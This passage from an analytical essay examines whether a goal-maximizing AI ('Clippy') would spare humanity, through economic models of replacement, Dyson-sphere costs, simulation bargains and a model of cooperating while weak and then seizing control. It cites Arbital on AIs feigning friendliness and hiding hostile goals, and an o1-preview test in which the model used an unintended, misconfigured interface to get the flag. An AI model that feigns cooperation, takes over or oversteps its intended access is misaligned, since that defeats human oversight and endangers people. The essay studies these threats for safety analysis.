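Let T be 6, M be 7 and K be 50. If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 5, so the AI taxes humans. If δ is 0.99, the right-hand side falls to 0.5, so the AI replaces them. A more patient AI will replace humans for a smaller improvement in output. Clippy is as patient as an agent can be, because it values each second of a paperclip's existence equally, whenever it comes. Patience, which Thompson counts as a protection, protects humans only while the AI has no better way to get zinc.

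Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't need human inputs, has no interest in what humans own, and harms them only through side effects such as pollution, which they could pay it to reduce. But Clippy could not need human workers and still want the zinc, land and sunlight.

### Mohseni's model: how much does the AI need people?

Mohseni includes replacement from the start. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI getting the rest. Five quantities describe the situation:

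| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | The AI's capability, or how far each unit of resources advances its goal |
| x̄ | The smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
| θ | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that remains if humans get less than x̄ |
| s | The productivity of resources in human hands, which was 1 before AI |
| α | The AI's alignment, or the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |

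The AI produces κ(1 − x) if humans' share of resources, x, is at least x̄, and θκ(1 − x) if it is less. If θ is 0, the AI can produce nothing without people, and if θ is 1, people add nothing to its output. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx). Before AI, humans had all the resources, so x and s were both 1. Welfare depends only on s times x, so a share of 1/s makes humans exactly as well off as they were before AI.

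For Clippy, α = 0. The following illustration, computed from Mohseni's formulas, uses s = 4 and x̄ = 0.1. Humans then need a share of 0.25 to match their position before AI. The table gives the AI's output from three ways of dividing the resources:

| Independence | Humans get 0.25 | Humans get 0.1 | Humans get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 0.75κ | 0.9κ | 0.5κ |
| θ = 0.8 | 0.75κ | 0.9κ | 0.8κ |
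| θ = 0.95 | 0.75κ | 0.9κ | 0.95κ |

Giving humans 0.25 is better for the AI than taking everything only while θ, which measures how well the AI can manage without people, is below 0.75. But the AI does even better by giving them only the 0.1 that keeps them productive, which leaves them about half as well off as before AI. Once θ exceeds 0.9, the AI does best by taking everything. Its capability, κ, doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies every option equally.

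If humans can bargain, they might get more than 0.1. But bargaining guarantees them only what they would have without a deal, and that could be much less than they had before AI, because the AI might fight them or outbid them for land and energy. Humans might also be able to threaten damage. If θ is 1, they can get more than 0.25 only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce. A fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of that output as the AI becomes more capable.

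Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. Even with an AI that didn't care about humans, some division would have left both sides better off than without each other in 62.3% of the combinations. But the two sides agreed on such a division in only 36.8% of them, because the AI often had enough bargaining power to get a division that left humans worse off. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

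In this model, comparative advantage means only that θ is below 1. For trade to keep humans as well off as before, the fraction they add to the AI's output, 1 − θ, must be larger than the share of resources they need. Competition between AIs could raise the human share to 1 − θ at most, which limits how much Thompson's rival AIs could help. If several similar groups of humans can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

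Mohseni compares this with partnerships in biology, which often end when one partner stops needing the other. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, the structure that supplies energy in most complex cells, after acquiring a biochemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary.

### Where the models differ

Thompson and Mohseni reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about human labour. In Thompson's model, the AI has no opportunity to replace human producers, while Mohseni allows the AI's need for them to fall to zero. Mohseni also assumes that humans and the AI draw on the same resources, so whatever people eat or build on is unavailable to the AI. In Thompson's model, they compete only for the zinc that humans produce. Thompson also asks whether humanity escapes complete plunder, while Mohseni asks whether it stays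 as well off as before AI. A humanity that pays heavy taxes to an AI forever would meet Thompson's standard but might fail Mohseni's.

Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AIs will need humans less as they become more capable. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case θ would never reach 1. This objection is serious for real economies but weaker for Clippy, which would have good reason to build replacements for people and plenty of time to do it. Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, but Clippy can't, because it always wants more matter and energy.

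The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that humans and AIs could trade repeatedly and both gain. But they set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from ..." (quoted in Mohseni). These rights would give an AI a reason to keep trading only while it expected to gain more from future trade than from taking what humans have.

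## When could a kind policy pass, and which agents does the test cover?

Clippy has no use for human workers once it can replace them, but a kind policy could still get it more paperclips by some means other than trade. Sparing people might use so few resources that even a small benefit would outweigh the loss. Many optimists think it would, because Earth is a tiny part of the solar system.

### The price of sunlight

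An AI that wanted all of the Sun's energy could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for it. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares that gap with the whole sphere. Earth's disc has an area of πR², where R is Earth's radius. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, at distance d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth therefore intercepts this fraction of the Sun's output:

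πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. He could easily afford to give you $77, but that gives him no reason to do it. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random in $77 gifts, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

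Clippy would get nothing in return for the gap, so its choice rule rejects even a loss this small.

An AI that did care about people would not need a large solar system to support them, either. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output, and a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Clippy might lose more from delay than from leaving Earth its sunlight. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, considers an AI in a hurry to expand into space. The fastest way to start might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach forever, or about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. Those galaxies are worth vastly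 more to Clippy than the sunlight Earth receives.

### A little care for humans

Suppose an agent mostly wants paperclips but also cares slightly about people, giving human survival a weight of w and its own share of the Sun's output a weight of 1 − w. Sparing Earth then adds w to the agent's utility and subtracts (1 − w) × 4.5 × 10^-10, so the agent spares Earth whenever w is above about 4.5 × 10^-10. Clippy's w is exactly zero, but a real AI's might not be.

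Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this possibility in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Soares had argued that a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone because it could use the energy in living things as well as the Sun's. He added that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

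Christiano estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity, so even a faint preference about people, for or against, would decide whether it killed them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and human societies would spend more than that on many goals that most people barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well. Christiano expects the preferences of advanced AIs to be messy too, and doubts that anyone can be confident they won't care at all about the civilization that built them. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, rather than 99%. Elsewhere he added that humans, our one example of a highly intelligent species, devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want.

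Soares replied that the essay was only about an AI that didn't care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he didn't expect this to save us. People who want to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI with similar feelings about humanity might replace us with an improved copy. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it might act that way for many reasons.

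Soares's reply in effect applies the heuristic again to the part of the goal that concerns people. An AI that likes a certain kind of creature would keep existing humans only if they were the best available way to satisfy that liking, and they probably aren't. But the reply doesn't work against every kind of care. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes niceness as giving some weight to what others want. For an agent that is nice in this sense, people's wish not to die is itself a reason not to kill them, and replacing them with improved copies wouldn't satisfy that wish. Christiano had this sort of care in mind, and thought that a kind agent whose help was unwelcome would try to help another way. Soares thought this sort of care was a narrow target, though the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and alter them instead of killing them.

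The two therefore roughly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity, but disagree about what training instills in an AI. The paperclip heuristic can't settle that disagreement because it assumes we already know the agent's goal.

### Payment from outside

An agent that doesn't care about people might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. The reward could come from whoever is running the world as a simulation, or from a distant civilization that wants humans to survive. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and it also appears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

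An argument of this kind has the form that the heuristic demands, because it names a benefit in paperclips that Clippy can get only by being kind. Clippy should accept the offer if

probability of payment × size of payment > cost of sparing humans

Taking the gap in the Dyson sphere as the only cost, some invented numbers show how the answer can go either way:

| Probability of payment | Payment, as a share of the Sun's output | Expected payment | Does it exceed 4.5 × 10^-10? |
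|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 10^-9 | Yes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 10^-10 | No |
| 1 in a billion | All of it | 10^-9 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 billion | All of it | 10^-10 | No |

The probability in this formula has to be the amount by which kindness raises the chance of a reward. If unknown simulators are just as likely to reward an AI for killing humans, or for building giant gold obelisks, these possibilities cancel out and Clippy has no reason to be kind. Soares has raised this objection, saying there is no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans.

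Matolcsi tries to supply the reason by proposing that humanity, if it builds a superintelligence that shares its values, should later simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds and changes its own code so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, the people running the simulation give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, the best it can expect is a server to run on. An AI that takes over the real world would know that it might be in one of these simulations.

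Let s be the AI's probability that it is in such a simulation. Sparing Earth earns ten planets if it is, and costs one planet if it isn't, so kindness pays when

10s > 1 − s

So s must be above 1/11, or about 9%. An offer of a million planets would lower the threshold to about one in a million. The deal would take more resources if it caused a delay. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million of the reachable resources, allowing for alien civilizations that might claim territory first. He thinks enough people would agree to give one part in ten million in return, which again makes the threshold about 9%.

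Soares doubted that humanity's chances of success were high enough to support such a deal. Quantum physics may imply that history splits into many branches, and survivors in lucky branches could trade on behalf of people in unlucky ones. But if our branch was 75 coin-flips away from success, the lucky branches would make up only about one part in 10^23 of the total. Even by trading everything they had, their inhabitants would struggle to secure one star for the rest of us. Matolcsi replied that the deal depends on how often civilizations roughly like ours succeed, even if ours can't succeed from where it stands now, and that a successful one could run more simulations to make up for low odds.

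One commenter noted that a victorious AI could also run simulations, creating many worlds in which a young AI ignores humans and goes unpunished. It would have far more resources for this than humanity could expect to have. The commenter thought humans would get a share proportional to their original chance of winning, which might keep Earth going for a billion years or only for one. Another commenter doubted that anyone alive today could make a promise that binds their future selves. Someone replied that a young AI wouldn't know whether they would keep it, so it might put the chance at one half, which would still be enough. Matolcsi accepted that no such promise is truly binding, but he expects to keep his. He thinks a child who solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of any later fortune on action figures would usually do so.

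The payers also have to specify exactly what they are buying, or Clippy will supply the cheapest thing that qualifies. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, which would not keep those people alive. To account for this, Matolcsi would pay ten planets for humans left alone but only two for uploaded minds in a virtual world. If sparing Earth costs Clippy one planet and the uploads cost almost nothing, Clippy gains nine planets from the living humans and about two from the uploads, so it keeps the humans alive.

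Some of these arguments are written for the AI to read. Turchin (2021) addresses *Message to Any Future AI* mainly to an unfriendly AI and gives it practical reasons not to exterminate humanity. Matolcsi also hopes an AI will read his essay and take it as evidence that people would keep the bargain. But Clippy would act on either text only if it raised the estimated probability of a reward far enough.

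Nobody knows that probability to within many powers of ten, so we can't be confident in either direction. But the argument shows that a kind policy could pass the test even if Clippy cared about no one. Even then, humans would get only Earth. Matolcsi calls the loss of everything else a huge tragedy, and doesn't expect the bargain to prevent mass killing during an AI takeover.

### Good behaviour while weak

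Matolcsi's AI has to bind itself before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. Timing also matters because an agent that would probably lose a fight with humans may get more paperclips by cooperating until it is stronger.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares cooperation with takeover. A cooperative AI earns a reward r at every step, but at each step there is a probability p that humans will shut it down for good. The discount factor, here written γ, has the same meaning as in Thompson's model. If it takes over, it pays a cost C once and nobody can shut it down afterwards. The two policies are worth

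cooperate: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

take over: γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50r and takeover is worth 99r − C, so the AI takes over if C is less than about 49r. With γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 9.2r and takeover is worth at most 9r, so an impatient AI cooperates even if C is zero. As γ approaches 1, as in Clippy's case, the value of takeover grows without limit, while the value of cooperation never exceeds r/p, or 100r.

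Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds, so the model doesn't cover weak agents. It is easy to extend. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, and humans shut the AI down for good if it fails. An attempt is then worth 99qr − C. Let C be 10r and q be 0.6:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempt takeover now | 49r |
| Cooperate forever | 50r |
| Cooperate for ten steps, then attempt takeover with q = 0.95 | 78r |

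The best policy here is to cooperate for ten steps and then attack. During those ten steps the AI behaves exactly like one that will cooperate forever, so we can't infer from its good conduct what it will do on the eleventh. According to Arbital, we should likewise expect an AI that understands its situation to pretend to be friendly, hide hostile thoughts and keep its programmers from learning anything that might lead them to change its goal. People can't make such an AI safe by testing whether it looks nice and switching it off if it doesn't.

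But an AI doesn't become steadily more dangerous as it grows stronger. Christiano thinks humans are most likely to die because AIs are fighting one another, or because a fairly weak AI can't win without killing. A very powerful AI gains almost nothing by killing humans, because they barely inconvenience it. During a struggle, though, a few days' advantage could decide who gets everything. Matolcsi likewise says that his proposed payment is negligible compared with what an AI would gain by being the first to take over. A kind policy could therefore pass the test while an AI is weak, fail during the takeover, and perhaps pass again afterwards if someone is paying the AI to be kind.

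### Agents outside the test

Clippy is a specifically defined agent, and the heuristic applies to other agents only as far as they resemble Clippy. Arbital exempts an agent with two unusual features: bounded goals, which it can achieve with limited effort in a limited region of space and time, and a utility function that penalizes side effects. Such an agent might take only the resources its task requires.

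A goal that looks bounded can still give an agent a reason to use more resources. An agent that wants one button kept pressed has a reason to use up another star if that would raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Most possible utility functions lack both features, so engineers would have to build them in, and Arbital warns that an agent will revert to the default if they fail.

Bounded goals would also make rewards from outside more attractive. An AI that wants only to survive gains little from one more planet, but has a lot to lose if it is in a simulation. Matolcsi would guarantee the survival of a simulated AI of this kind if it handed power to a successor that shared human values. It would have a 50% chance of surviving if it merely spared Earth, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed people needlessly. He admits that the AI might prefer to conquer the universe and then reward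 simulated copies of itself.

The test is also less reliable for an agent that isn't yet efficient, since the agent may miss the better policy. An agent that values one particular oak tree won't cut it down for timber, even if most other agents would. The same is true of an agent that values particular people.

Arbital explicitly presents instrumental convergence as a description of the range of possible agents, not a forecast. It doesn't cover how likely developers are to want a limited agent, try to build one or succeed. Estimating what AI companies will produce requires evidence about those companies and their methods.

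### Are real systems maximizers?

A common objection is that nobody is building anything like Clippy. Liking paperclips doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous. Carlsmith imagines a sect of law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips. They are harmless because they also care about others and respect other people's property. Real AI systems might also have mixed motives, or might stop when they have done enough.

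Yudkowsky answers the last possibility by arguing that an agent content with "good enough" may still build a maximizer, since a maximizer would produce a good enough result. Similarly, a lazy person who could create hard-working genies might do so to avoid work. This shows that such an agent's goal allows it to build a maximizer, but not that it would choose to. An agent that wants a million paperclips could also run one small factory and stop. Its choice depends on what else it cares about. It might favour the maximizer if it dislikes effort, but would favour the factory if it is penalized for side effects.

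Yudkowsky also argues, more simply, that developers would replace an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. An easygoing AI can't cure cancer, so it isn't the most profitable kind, and competitors would carry on even if OpenAI stopped. This argument depends on market incentives, so it would no longer hold if a treaty shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere, as he wants.

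Yudkowsky cites a test of OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model from 2024, as evidence that training already produces persistence. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. The model had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, but a fault in the test software kept that program from starting. The model scanned the network and found a misconfigured control interface for the machine that ran the test. It used this interface to list the running programs and briefly tried to repair the broken one. When that failed, it started a new copy with a command to print the flag, then read the flag from the log.

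The model reached its goal by a better route that the testers hadn't planned for, as an efficient maximizer would. Arbital had suggested in 2016 that reinforcement could produce such habits even in a system that doesn't understand why they work. But this was a single episode with a goal that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI reported that the barriers it relied on to contain the model had held. A superintelligence might have quite different goals, and the test couldn't have revealed them. The task ended once the model had the flag, so the test also couldn't show whether the model would have sought anything more.
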